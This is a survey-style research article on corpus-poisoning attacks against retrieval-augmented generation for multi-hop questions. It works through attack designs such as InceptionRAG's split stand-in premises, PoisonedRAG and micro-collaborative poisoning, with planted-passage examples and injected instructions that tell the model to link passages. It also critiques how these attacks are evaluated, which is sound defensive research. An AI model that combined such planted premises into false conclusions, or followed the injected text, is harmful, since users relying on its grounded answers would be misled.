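# Compositional attacks on retrieval-augmented generation in multi-document question answering

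## How a system answers a question from several documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a search component and a language model. The search component fetches passages from an external collection of documents, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. Developers use RAG in products such as company knowledge assistants, legal research tools and medical information systems (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, 2026).

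Many questions put to a retrieval-augmented generation system can't be answered from a single passage. The model has to take a fact from each of two documents and draw a conclusion that neither states, which is called the combination step. A compositional attack corrupts this step. The attacker plants or edits text so that the model reaches a wrong answer by combining pieces of evidence that would not produce it separately. Each piece may look harmless when read alone, and may even be true.

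### From a question to an answer

The collection of documents is called the corpus. An operator first cuts it into passages of a chosen length, since whole documents are too long to search precisely. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemistry questions, used passages of 220 words that overlapped by 50 words.

An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a question q arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and scores each passage d against it, most simply by the dot product of the two vectors:

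score(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

where E stands for the embedding. The retriever, the component that does this ranking, keeps the k passages with the highest scores, known as the top-k. Older retrievers compare weighted word counts instead of embeddings, but the procedure is otherwise the same. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question. It carries no information about whether the passage is true, and because the retriever scores each passage on its own, it carries none about how two passages fit together either.

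The system then puts the question and the k passages into a single prompt, and the language model, here called the generator, writes the answer. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacking such systems, writes the set of retrieved passages as C = R(q, D), where R is the retriever, q is the question and D is the corpus. The generator then produces an answer y according to P(y | q, C), the probability of that answer given the question and the passages. This expression treats C as one block of text and does not record which passage supports which part of y.

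Practitioners call an answer "grounded" when it rests on retrieved passages. Grounding lets the system use documents that are private or newer than the model's training data, and it lets readers check the answer against the passages. The system also depends on those passages. When Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) took the documents away from a set of small models in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, accuracy fell almost to zero. But grounding does not ensure that the passages are true, or that a conclusion drawn from two of them follows. Astaraki and colleagues measure grounding as the share of sentences in the model's partial answers that at least one retrieved snippet supports. A series of sentences could score perfectly on that measure and still combine facts about two different things.

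### Questions that need more than one passage

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires joining facts from two or more passages. In a typical example from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the question is which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. A passage about the tournament names the player as Buddy Hield, and a short biography of Hield gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. Hield is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one fact to the next, and his name is not in the question. The system must find his name, substitute it for the description in the question, and then look up his team. If it substitutes a different name, the second lookup can work correctly and still return the wrong team.

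A comparison question has no bridge to find, so a system can look up the facts in either order. To say whether the bands Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country, it needs one passage that places Iron Maiden in the United Kingdom and another that places AC/DC in Australia. It then compares the two countries and answers no. Yang and colleagues worded the question carefully. If they had asked which of the two bands is from the UK, a system would have needed only the Iron Maiden article.

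Most research on this subject uses three test sets. For HotpotQA, the oldest, crowd workers read pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions meant to require both. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built MuSiQue by chaining existing single-step questions wherever the answer to one was an entity named in the next. For example, to find the currency used where Billy Giles died, a system must find that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

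The third set, 2WikiMultihopQA, has four question types, which *ConRAG* (2026) lists as comparison, inference, compositional and bridge comparison. The compositional type is the ordinary bridge question. Inference questions combine two relations into one, so the wording doesn't indicate the bridge. In an example from *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), one passage says that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, another says that Krishna Shah was the father of Rudra Shah, and the question is who Dambar Shah's grandchild was. Bridge comparisons need even more passages. For example, a system has to identify the directors of two films before it can say whether they share a nationality. The supporting facts lie in two to four paragraphs, according to *Locate Then Ask* (2022).

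| Test set | Hops | Questions | Passages supplied per question | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 112,779 | 10 | Crowd workers, from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 24,814 | 20 | Chains of existing single-step questions |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2 to 4 | 192,606 | 10 | Hand-written composition rules |

The supplied passages include the ones that contain the answer and some distractors, which resemble the question but do not help answer it. Researchers can also discard these passages and have the system search a whole corpus instead.

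### One search or several

The system's first difficulty is finding the right passages itself. Yang and colleagues tested a question-answering model of the time with ten supplied passages and again when it had to search Wikipedia. They scored it by F1, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. When the model had to search, its score fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both of its subjects, so one search can find both articles, while a bridge question names only the first.

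That retriever matched word counts, and modern embeddings would do better. They would still face the same obstacle, though, because the best search term for the second passage is a name that the system learns only from the first. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer RAG designs, identifies the same problem, that what a system must retrieve for a later step depends on what it has deduced in an earlier one.

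Agentic RAG addresses this problem by having the model search repeatedly and write each new query from what it has already read. In the version that Astaraki and colleagues built, the first search uses the user's question and returns ten passages. The model writes a partial answer, such as the name of the bridge entity, and then either issues a new query or finishes. It may search up to five times, and it keeps the two best passages from each earlier search.

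One study tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 1,186 chemistry questions under three conditions. Mean accuracy was 37% with no passages, 69% with all the right passages supplied at once, and 81% with repeated search.

For the middle figure, the models were given exactly the passages from which the question had been written, with no distractors. Even a four-hop question came with only about 750 tokens (word fragments) of text, yet the models still got nearly a third of the questions wrong. Astaraki and colleagues call it a "composition failure" when the retrieved evidence contains the correct entity or claim but the final answer is wrong.

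They credit the gain from 69% to 81% largely to searching in stages, but their control experiment suggests that most of the benefit on these questions came from writing out how the passages fit together. When they kept the fixed passages but told the model to reason step by step in writing, GPT-4o went from 56.3% to 78.1%, compared with 82.0% with repeated search. Across the three models tested this way, written reasoning alone recovered about four fifths of the advantage of repeated search. The right evidence was already supplied in these tests, whereas in ordinary use repeated search also helps find the second passage.

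Repeated search can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only with repeated search, but it lost about 11% that it had answered correctly from the fixed passages, for a net gain of 2.7 points. Each query depends on the model's earlier conclusions, including its mistakes, and some attacks target this dependence.

### How a model joins two facts in its context

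The most detailed account of what happens inside the generator comes from a toy model. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) with only three layers. Each prompt contained five chains of symbols of the form A→B, B→C, shuffled together, and ended with the first symbol of one chain. The correct output was that chain's last symbol.

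After training, the first layer tagged each symbol with the one before it in its pair, so B was tagged with A, and C with B. In the second layer, the query symbol A attended to the symbol tagged with A, which was the bridge, B, and copied it. In the third, the query, now carrying B, attended to the symbol tagged with B and so arrived at C. Guo and colleagues use the term "sequential query" for this process of two lookups in which the result of the first is the key for the second.

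For roughly the first 400 training steps, the network learned a cruder method of telling end symbols from bridge symbols and then guessing evenly among the five ends. It switched abruptly to the sequential query at around step 800.

Guo and colleagues also found the crude version in real models. Given one chain of facts (a species, its genus, the genus's family), the seven-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 named the right family. When they added a second, unrelated chain, the probability of the right answer fell by half, as it would if the model were guessing between the two chains. Fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts fixed this. Those prompts contained only one distracting chain, but the fix also worked with five chains in the prompt. The model seems to need little training to learn to follow the right chain, but pre-training alone had not taught it to do so.

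Newer work on models of similar size has found similar results. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with birth years, some stated directly and others that had to be inferred from a statement that two people were born in the same year. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the stated years, but most stayed near random guessing on the inferred ones, at eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. According to the paper, larger models trained on more data may well do better. The models also had to give the year immediately, without writing any intermediate steps. Current reasoning models write a good deal before they answer, so they do much of the combination step in text, by writing down the bridge and then using it.

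A retrieval system also returns documents that are irrelevant to the question. Zhang, Meng and Collier gave models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 18 documents, only two of which were relevant, and varied the positions of those two. Ministral 8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions exactly when both were near the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each place, it answered 21.5%, which is below the average of the other two results and closer to the worse one. They call this the weakest link effect, in which the least visible fact roughly determines how well the model answers.

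They then told the models which two documents to use. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the evidence was near the end of the context, and they conclude that the models mostly fail to find the evidence and can combine it once they do. This is probably partly right, but they acknowledge that pointing out two of the 18 documents also makes combining them easier. Llama 3.1 8B also reached only 40% when given just the two documents it needed, though the scoring required the exact answer string. Qwen3 8B in its thinking mode, which reasons at length, did as well with the distractors as without them. They tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the effect applies to today's strongest models.

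Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes a fact hard for a model to use. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy falls as distractors push the relevant facts further apart, and falls severely when the order of the premises does not match the steps of the argument. Zhang, Meng and Collier found that distance made little difference once they held fixed the region of the context where the facts appeared. On either account, the arrangement of the documents affects the answer even when their content stays the same.

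A database finds the parent company of Merrill Lynch by following a stored link from one record to another, regardless of where the record sits or how confidently it is worded. Zhou and colleagues use this example to show what RAG lacks. The generator has no stored link to follow, so it must infer from prose which entity fills the slot. It makes this inference using the same probability distribution that produces the wording of the answer. The standard pipeline has no separate component to check whether two passages refer to the same person, or whether the text states a connection or merely suggests one.

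### Shortcuts in the test sets

Models sometimes answer multi-hop questions correctly without joining facts. In 2019 and 2020, Min and colleagues, Chen and Durrett, and an earlier paper by Trivedi's group showed that models could score well on existing benchmarks while skipping some of the steps. Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel made the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The model is meant to identify the writer as Kurt Vonnegut and then find his novel. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the title without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

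The HotpotQA paper had estimated that about 6% of the dataset's questions needed only one paragraph. The two findings are compatible. In the Vonnegut case, a careful reader would want both paragraphs to be sure that this is the right author, but a model can make a good guess from one.

Trivedi and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why a model may do better by skipping steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all k steps right with probability at most pᵏ, which shrinks as the chain grows. If it can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, that shortcut succeeds with probability r however long the chain is. With p = 0.9 and four steps, working through the whole chain succeeds at most about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time gives more correct answers.

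MuSiQue therefore removed the bridge from each second-step question and discarded the question if a trained model could still answer it. Only 26.5% of the second-step questions remained. A model restricted to one paragraph scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on the earlier datasets. However, the filter could only catch questions that 2021 models could answer, and it offers limited protection against a newer shortcut, answering from memory. Astaraki and colleagues avoided HotpotQA partly because so much of it has leaked into training data.

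If an attacker plants two passages and the system gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted, the model may have joined the passages. It may also have taken the answer from one of them by the same kind of shortcut, in which case the second passage had no effect and the attack was not compositional. An attack that falsifies the bridge can also fail because the model never used the bridge, which makes the system look more robust than it is. Other things being equal, a result on MuSiQue is better evidence of joining than the same result on HotpotQA.

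### What the attacker can do

Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents in a system's corpus to change its answers. The usual threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker's powers, is that the attacker can add or edit only some of the documents and controls neither the model nor the user's question. This is plausible wherever a corpus draws on public web pages, forums, wikis or vendors' product documentation.

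Studies differ in what they allow the attacker to do. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker add a few documents to a much larger corpus but not change or delete existing ones. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker reorder sentences, change tone and formatting, and insert true statements, within a limit on how much of the text may change. In both cases, the attacker can query the system beforehand and observe its behaviour, but has no access to the model's parameters.

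An attacker who cannot control the question may still be able to anticipate it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer for the system to give, called the target answer, and prepares text for that pair in advance. The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions for which the system gives the target answer.

A planted document also has to reach the model. Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's objective as the probability that the retriever returns the planted passages times the probability that the generator then gives the target answer. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues measure only the second probability and assume that the edited document has been retrieved. Retrieval can matter a good deal when an attack needs two planted passages in the same prompt. If each passage independently had an 80% chance of making the top-k, both would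 be there 64% of the time.

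## What makes an attack compositional, and how to test for it

### Ordinary poisoning

In most poisoning attacks, each planted passage contains the whole false claim, so the attack can work even if only one of them reaches the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) introduced the standard example, which many later studies use as a baseline. For instance, to make the model answer "Tim Cook" when asked who the CEO of OpenAI is, the attacker plants five passages that each present Cook as the CEO.

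Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted passage. It must rank in the top-k for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the target answer when it reads that passage alone (the generation condition). They reason that a passage that works alone will probably still work among other passages. To meet both conditions, they write each passage in two parts, one to make it resemble the question and one to carry the false claim. Before planting the passage, they test the claim by giving a language model only the claim and the question. If the model does not give the target answer, they generate a new version of the claim. This took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts per passage on average.

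They also tested passages that met only one condition, using Natural Questions, a test set of mostly single-step questions answered from a Wikipedia corpus of 2.7 million texts. When the planted passages merely repeated the question, the retriever put all five in its top five results, but the system gave the target answer only 3% of the time. When the passages contained the false claims without the part that aids retrieval, the retriever found about half of them and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. Passages with both parts succeeded on 97%.

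The full attack reached 99% on HotpotQA. Each planted passage supplies the final answer directly, so a model that accepts it doesn't need to find the bridge entity. The result is therefore not evidence that the attack corrupts the joining of facts, even though HotpotQA's questions are multi-hop.

### The four-context test

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, give an exact criterion for the compositional case. They divide the retrieved passages into the legitimate evidence A, the injected passage B and the remaining background H. They then put the same question to the same model with four different contexts. Let T be 1 if the model gives the target answer from a context and 0 if it does not. The attack is compositional on that question when

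T(A + B + H) = 1 and T(A + H) = T(B + H) = T(H) = 0

Dahal and Xiong call this a "strict case".

Suppose a user asks which city the maker of the Tarrow pump has its head office in. A is a genuine product page that names Corvane Engineering as the maker. The background H contains pump reviews and a genuine profile that places Corvane in Leeds. The attacker plants B, a false notice that Corvane has moved its head office to Bristol. B does not mention the pump.

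| Context | What the model can work out | Answer if the attack is compositional |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + H | Corvane makes the pump and has moved to Bristol | Bristol |
| A + H | Corvane makes the pump and is in Leeds | Leeds |
| B + H | Corvane has moved to Bristol, but nothing links it to the pump | Cannot tell |
| H | Corvane is in Leeds, but nothing links it to the pump | Cannot tell |

An attack is most likely to fail this test on B + H. If Corvane is the only company whose address appears in the remaining passages, the model may guess Bristol without knowing who makes the pump, which is the same shortcut as in the Vonnegut example.

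The run with H alone is still needed even though the target answer did not appear with A or B added. A model might answer Bristol from memory when it has little evidence, then stop giving that answer once a relevant passage is added.

Dahal and Xiong also define a stronger version, the "strict newly induced case", in which the system must not give the target answer from the clean corpus either. Testing on the clean corpus differs from the A + H run, where they remove B but leave its place among the k passages in the prompt empty, so the model receives four passages instead of five. With a clean corpus, the retriever would have filled that place with a genuine passage, possibly one that settles the question.

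Some attackers plant both of the passages that combine to produce the target answer. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang and colleagues plant one passage that states the target answer as a fact about something similar to the subject of the question, and another that says the two are the same. In the pump example, one planted passage would place a different firm in Bristol and the other would identify that firm as the maker of the Tarrow pump. The same test works with the two injected passages, B₁ and B₂, in place of A and B. The target answer must appear under B₁ + B₂ + H, but not under B₁ + H, B₂ + H or H alone.

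If the attack also relies on a genuine passage, there are three pieces to add or remove, so there are eight contexts to run. In general, n pieces require 2ⁿ contexts. Removing one piece at a time needs only n + 1 runs, but with three or more pieces it could miss a case where a single passage is enough on its own and adding a second makes the attack fail.

In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of planted passages of each kind from one to five, so they never tested either kind alone. Their results show that the attack works when both kinds are present, but not how often it would have worked with only one.

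### Several planted passages can each work alone

Dahal and Xiong ran removal experiments on PoisonedRAG. They used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, retrieved the top five passages, and had Llama-3-8B answer. They injected either one or five passages per question. For each answer that contained the target, they reran the model without any of the injected passages. They also ran it with each injected passage as the only context.

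| | HotpotQA, 1 injected | HotpotQA, 5 injected | Natural Questions, 1 injected | Natural Questions, 5 injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in answer, clean corpus | 17 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Target in answer, poisoned corpus | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Target in poisoned answer but not in clean answer | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Of these, target gone after removal | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| One injected passage enough by itself | 57 of 60 | 96 of 96 | 60 of 64 | 91 of 92 |

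On HotpotQA, a single passage was enough in 57 of 60 successes with one injected passage and in all 96 with five. Only one of the newly induced HotpotQA successes in the table passed the four-context test. Larger models behaved similarly. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a single passage was enough in 54 of 57 successes with one injected passage and in all 95 with five.

In the clean-corpus row, 17 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's target before anyone had planted anything, compared with 2 on Natural Questions. HotpotQA's comparison questions may explain part of the difference, because they often name the wrong answer and a model may repeat it. Whatever the cause, a raw success count of 60 overstates the attack's effect.

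Injecting more passages raised the number of successful attacks on HotpotQA from 60 to 96, apparently by crowding out genuine evidence. With one injected passage, the attack succeeded on 10 of the 21 questions for which the retriever still returned all the supporting evidence, and on 19 of the 22 for which it returned none. With five, the injected passages filled every top-five list, so the model had no genuine passage to combine them with.

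If a passage produces the target answer when run alone, the other passages were not supplying a missing step, though they may still have influenced the model when it read them all. The number of planted documents is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack is compositional. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) spreads its attack over several passages in different styles, but it keeps a passage only if a checking model can recover the target answer from that passage alone, so the attack is distributed but, by design, not compositional. A single planted passage can be half of a compositional attack if a genuine passage supplies the other half, although only 7 of the 27 successes in Dahal and Xiong's own 311-question trial of this kind met the strict criterion.

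### Attacks that look similar

Repetition that looks like consensus is the hardest case to separate. According to *One Shot Dominance* (2025), models are more likely to give answers that recur across the retrieved documents, so an attacker can gain by planting several passages that seem to agree independently. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes a version in which five documents each weakly support the same false claim, by default in about 24 words of a 120-word paragraph.

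An attack like this could pass the two-passage test without the model making any inference. If a model believes a claim only when it sees it twice, each passage will fail alone and the pair will succeed. One way to check is to replace B₂ with a paraphrase of B₁. The attack should still succeed if it relies on repetition, but fail if it needs a separate step from each passage. Pereira and colleagues ran a regression over 108 system configurations and found that success rose when the system retrieved more passages and when the attacker poisoned two databases instead of one. That is consistent with weak signals adding up, but because they did not remove or swap passages, it leaves open whether one of the five documents accounted for most of the effect.

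Indirect prompt injection is easier to distinguish from a compositional attack because it plants instructions for the model to follow rather than evidence for it to use in its answer. An attack can do both. In *InceptionRAG*, for example, some of the text that Zhang and colleagues append to their passages instructs the model to connect those passages.

An attacker can also put a whole chain of evidence inside one document. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, does this and adds signs of authority such as institutional endorsements. It averaged 87.0% success on HotpotQA across six models. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plants a single document containing a line of reasoning that imitates the model's own, and succeeded on 80% of HotpotQA questions with the reasoning model Qwen3. The model may go through several steps in reading such a document, but the document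 contains all of them, so the target answer would also appear under B + H.

*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) plants contradictions that make the model reason more than it needs to. Five commercial reasoning models produced 5 to 25 times as many reasoning tokens, with no loss of accuracy. Since the attacker has no target answer, the four-context test does not apply.

Researchers have not settled on names for these attacks. Dahal and Xiong call their combination of one injected passage with genuine evidence "split-knowledge", and Zhang and colleagues describe *InceptionRAG* as "implicit logic induction". Dahal and Xiong's earlier *TopoGuard* (2026) uses "split-knowledge" more broadly, for a set of passages that divides into harmless groups on loosely related topics but misleads as a whole. Its example pairs two statements it treats as true, that Boeing has its main facilities in Seattle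 and that Seattle is a centre of drug trafficking. Together, they might lead a model to link Boeing with crime. In their main detection experiments, Dahal and Xiong label a set of passages as an attack because of how they assembled it, whether or not a model would draw the false conclusion. Their two papers' results on "split-knowledge attacks" therefore measure different things.

### Mentioning the answer and endorsing it

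Every count so far depends on a rule for deciding when a model has given the target answer. Zou and colleagues use substring matching, which counts a response as a success if the target answer appears anywhere in it. Exact matching would be too strict, because it would reject a full sentence that contains the target answer. Zou and colleagues also checked the Natural Questions responses by hand, and the resulting success rates differed from the substring-matching rates by at most 8 percentage points across five models.

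Substring matching can count a failed attack as a success. A model might reply that Corvane is in Leeds and that the notice about Bristol looks unreliable, and the rule would count this as a success for the attacker because the reply contains "Bristol".

Dahal and Xiong checked how much this matters by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, classify whether each saved answer endorsed the target. On HotpotQA with one injected passage and no defence, 60 answers contained the target string. GPT-4o-mini classified 35 of them as endorsements and 9 as uncertain. Even if all nine uncertain answers were endorsements, 16 of the 60 mentioned the target without endorsing it.

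| Undefended system | Target string present | Judged to endorse it | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 injected | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, 5 injected | 96 | 77 | 10 |
| Natural Questions, 1 injected | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, 5 injected | 92 | 59 | 25 |

These figures do not necessarily contradict the check by Zou and colleagues. Their setting was closest to the last row, where the gap could be as small as 8 points if every uncertain answer was really an endorsement. The gap is more clearly a problem with one injected passage, when genuine passages usually remain in the prompt and the model can weigh the false claim against them.

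The judge is fairly reliable when it gives a definite verdict. Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 outputs by hand without seeing which model or method had produced them, and 95 of these had a target to endorse. The judge gave a definite yes or no on 69 of the 95 and agreed with the human label on 64 of those (93%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower at 0.74, because two raters with the same proportions of yes and no would agree about 72% of the time by chance. If the judge's 26 uncertain verdicts count as disagreements, agreement falls to 64 of 95, or 67%. The sample deliberately included extra difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary answers may be higher. However, the human raters were the researchers themselves.

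*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also reported lower success rates for PoisonedRAG with a model as judge: 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on HotpotQA when scored by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 97% and 99% in the original paper. Other differences between the two set-ups may account for some of the drop.

Chen and colleagues keep string matching but make it stricter by requiring the target to be present and the correct answer to be absent. This excludes the reply that names both Leeds and Bristol, but it would still count a reply that rejected Bristol without offering an alternative as a success. It would also miss a reply that endorsed Bristol and dismissed Leeds as out of date.

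The scoring rule can also distort the four-context test, because it determines every value of T. Suppose the model reads B + H and replies that Corvane is in Bristol but that it cannot tell who makes the pump. Substring matching counts this as the target answer and rules out a case that may well be compositional. The opposite error occurs if the model reads all the passages and mentions Bristol only to dismiss it. Dahal and Xiong used string matching for their removal experiments, so some of the 57 passages that were "enough" alone may have produced only a mention of the target answer. That was probably uncommon, since a model that reads only one planted passage has no retrieved evidence against that passage.

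## Splitting a false claim across several documents

*InceptionRAG*, which Zhang and colleagues published at the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, plants the premises of an argument and leaves the model to draw the false conclusion. Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, by Pereira and colleagues, plants several weak hints that all favour the same wrong answer. Both attacks split a false claim so that no single document should look suspicious. Only InceptionRAG is designed to require the model to combine the premises, and its headline success rates are weaker evidence than they seem that models do this.

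### An argument with a stand-in

The attacker picks a stand-in that is similar to the subject of the question. One planted document links the target answer to the stand-in, and another claims that the stand-in and the subject match. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the question is which country won the 2018 World Cup, the target answer is Argentina, and the stand-in for the World Cup winner is the winner of the 2016 Olympic football tournament.

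1. Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament.
2. The team that won the 2016 Olympic tournament also won the 2018 World Cup.
3. Therefore, Argentina won the 2018 World Cup.

The attacker puts statements 1 and 2 in separate documents. Statement 3 appears in neither, and the model infers it if it reads both.

More generally, let t be the subject of the question, s the stand-in, f the attribute that the question asks about, and a the target answer. The inference is then

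f(s) = a and f(t) = f(s), therefore f(t) = a

This inference is valid, so if the target answer is wrong, at least one of the planted statements must be false. In the World Cup example both are false, since Brazil won the Olympic tournament and France won the World Cup. Splitting the claim still helps the attacker because neither document names a false winner of the 2018 World Cup. To detect that statement 2 is false, a checker needs the 2016 Olympic result as well as the 2018 World Cup result.

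Zhang and colleagues write the link between the stand-in and the subject as an identity, but the passages in their tests usually make a weaker claim. One test question is how many episodes the fourth season of the television drama *Chicago Fire* has. The stand-in is an invented series, *Seattle Fire*. One passage claims that its fourth season has 26 episodes, and the other claims that the two series have equally long fourth seasons, without giving a number. The model only has to accept that one attribute is equal. Because *Seattle Fire* does not exist, no genuine document is likely to contradict its episode count.

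A single genuine passage could answer the *Chicago Fire* question, so it is not a multi-hop question. The attack adds the second step. A system that handles only simple look-ups is therefore also vulnerable if its model makes the inference.

### Success rates with two planted passages

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a set of web-search questions with a corpus of 8.8 million documents. They planted two passages per question and had the retriever return ten. It nearly always returned both planted passages, along with eight genuine ones. The default generator was Gemini 2.0 Flash. They told it to give only a final answer and limited it to 100 tokens.

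With no defence, the full attack succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions, 90.3% of HotpotQA and 83.3% of MS-MARCO questions. Zhang and colleagues scored replies by substring matching, accepting either the target answer or a paraphrase from a prepared list. This method is less of a problem here than it was for PoisonedRAG, probably because such short replies leave little room to mention an answer and then reject it. Human judgments of a set of the answers gave success rates within five percentage points of the string-matching rates on all three test sets.

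Each comparison attack also used two planted passages. PoisonedRAG states the false answer outright, HijackRAG uses prepared text to override the model's behaviour, and the prompt-injection baseline gives the model explicit instructions. The lower rows of the table show the InceptionRAG passages with parts of the attack removed.

| Attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, success rate in % | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
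|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 32.3 | 76.2 | 51.3 |
| HijackRAG | 42.0 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| Prompt injection | 55.3 | 80.0 | 38.3 |
| InceptionRAG, full attack | 88.0 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
| Two passages, no added text | 42.0 | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| Two passages, untuned added text | 50.0 | 73.0 | 41.3 |
| Two passages, tuned added text, one try | 50.0 | 65.0 | 22.0 |

PoisonedRAG does far worse here than in its original tests, where its five planted passages could fill the whole top five.

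### What produced the headline figures

The row with no added text comes closest to measuring the effect of the logic alone. Without that text, the attack succeeded on 42.0%, 66.0% and 40.0% of questions in the three sets, which is substantial for two passages among ten but only about the level of the older attacks. It beat PoisonedRAG by ten points on Natural Questions and trailed it by about ten on each of the other two sets.

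Tuned, authority-style text appended to both passages, with up to 25 tries per question, raised the rate to the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this rise to the tuning, but their two ablation tables don't support that when read together. The first compares no added text, untuned text and tuned text, and gives the tuned text 88.0%, 90.3% and 83.3% on Gemini. The second compares one try with the full set of retries, and gives those same three figures to the version with retries. With a single try, the tuned text scored 50.0%, 65.0% and 22.0%. The row for tuned text in the first table therefore almost certainly includes the retries, and the comparison mixes two changes. (The tables also differ by one point for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, which looks like a slip.)

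Averaged over the three test sets and the three models in these tables (Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Grok 4 Fast), the passages alone succeeded 46% of the time. The rate was 50% with untuned text, 48% with tuned text and one try, and about 85% with tuned text and retries. Nearly all of the gain appeared only when the attacker could retry. Tuning might still have made the retries more likely to succeed, because they used variants of the tuned text. A run with untuned text and the same number of tries would show whether it did, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

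The MS-MARCO results contain a further discrepancy. In a breakdown of the successful attacks on Gemini, 51.9% succeeded on the first try, which is about 43% of all questions. The ablation gives 22.0% for what should be the same figure. If the higher figure is right, the tuned text raised the success rate on that test set about three points above that of the logic alone. If the lower one is right, the tuned text reduced the success rate considerably.

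Retries also complicate the comparison with other attacks. An attack with an independent 10% chance of success on each try has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. Real tries on the same question are far from independent, since every version fails on some questions, but the advantage is still large. Zhang and colleagues checked each try against the system under attack and do not report giving the three baselines similar retries. PoisonedRAG also retries failed passages, but without testing them on the full system. On a single try, InceptionRAG with tuned text did worse than the prompt-injection baseline on all three test sets.

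The headline figures describe a realistic threat from an attacker who can query a system freely, since such an attacker might well make 25 attempts. In most settings, the attack averages about two tries per success, after one-time tuning that takes 4,000 queries. The figures are a much weaker measure of how persuasive the two-passage argument is.

### Does the model join the two passages?

Zhang and colleagues never tested either passage without the other, though their examples suggest that one could be enough to mislead a model. They describe each passage as seemingly unrelated to the question when read alone, but both contain the question's wording so that the retriever will rank them highly. The passage about *Seattle Fire* contains the user's question about *Chicago Fire* and an episode count for *Seattle Fire*. A model could answer 26 from that passage alone, either by confusing the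 two titles or by using the only number in the passage.

The shortcut is even easier to take in their HotpotQA example, which asks what country of origin Bill Cosby and the cartoon *House of Cosbys* share. An invented comedian stands in for Cosby. The passage about this comedian contains the original question, then a near-copy with the comedian's name in place of Cosby's, followed directly by the target answer, Canada. The model may not need anything from the other passage.

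Dahal and Xiong found this kind of leak when they tested passages meant to work only alongside genuine evidence. Of the 27 successes with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, 17 also occurred when the model read the injected passage alone. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 14 of 18 successes did, and none of the 18 met the strict criterion. InceptionRAG plants both halves of the argument, so these proportions do not carry over to it directly, but they show that a passage written as half of an argument is often sufficient by itself.

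Some of the results are consistent with the model actually combining the planted passages. Under the same limit of two planted passages in ten, the argument without added text did better on Natural Questions than PoisonedRAG's direct false statements, which would be odd if the linking passage contributed nothing. Larger models also gave the target answer more often than small ones, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. But larger models are also better at following instructions, and some of the added text tells the model to connect the passages. The drop in success under their defence, HODOR, doesn't show whether the model combines the passages either. HODOR has the model answer from each document separately and then takes a majority vote, so two planted passages out of ten would usually lose whether or not they depended on each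 other.

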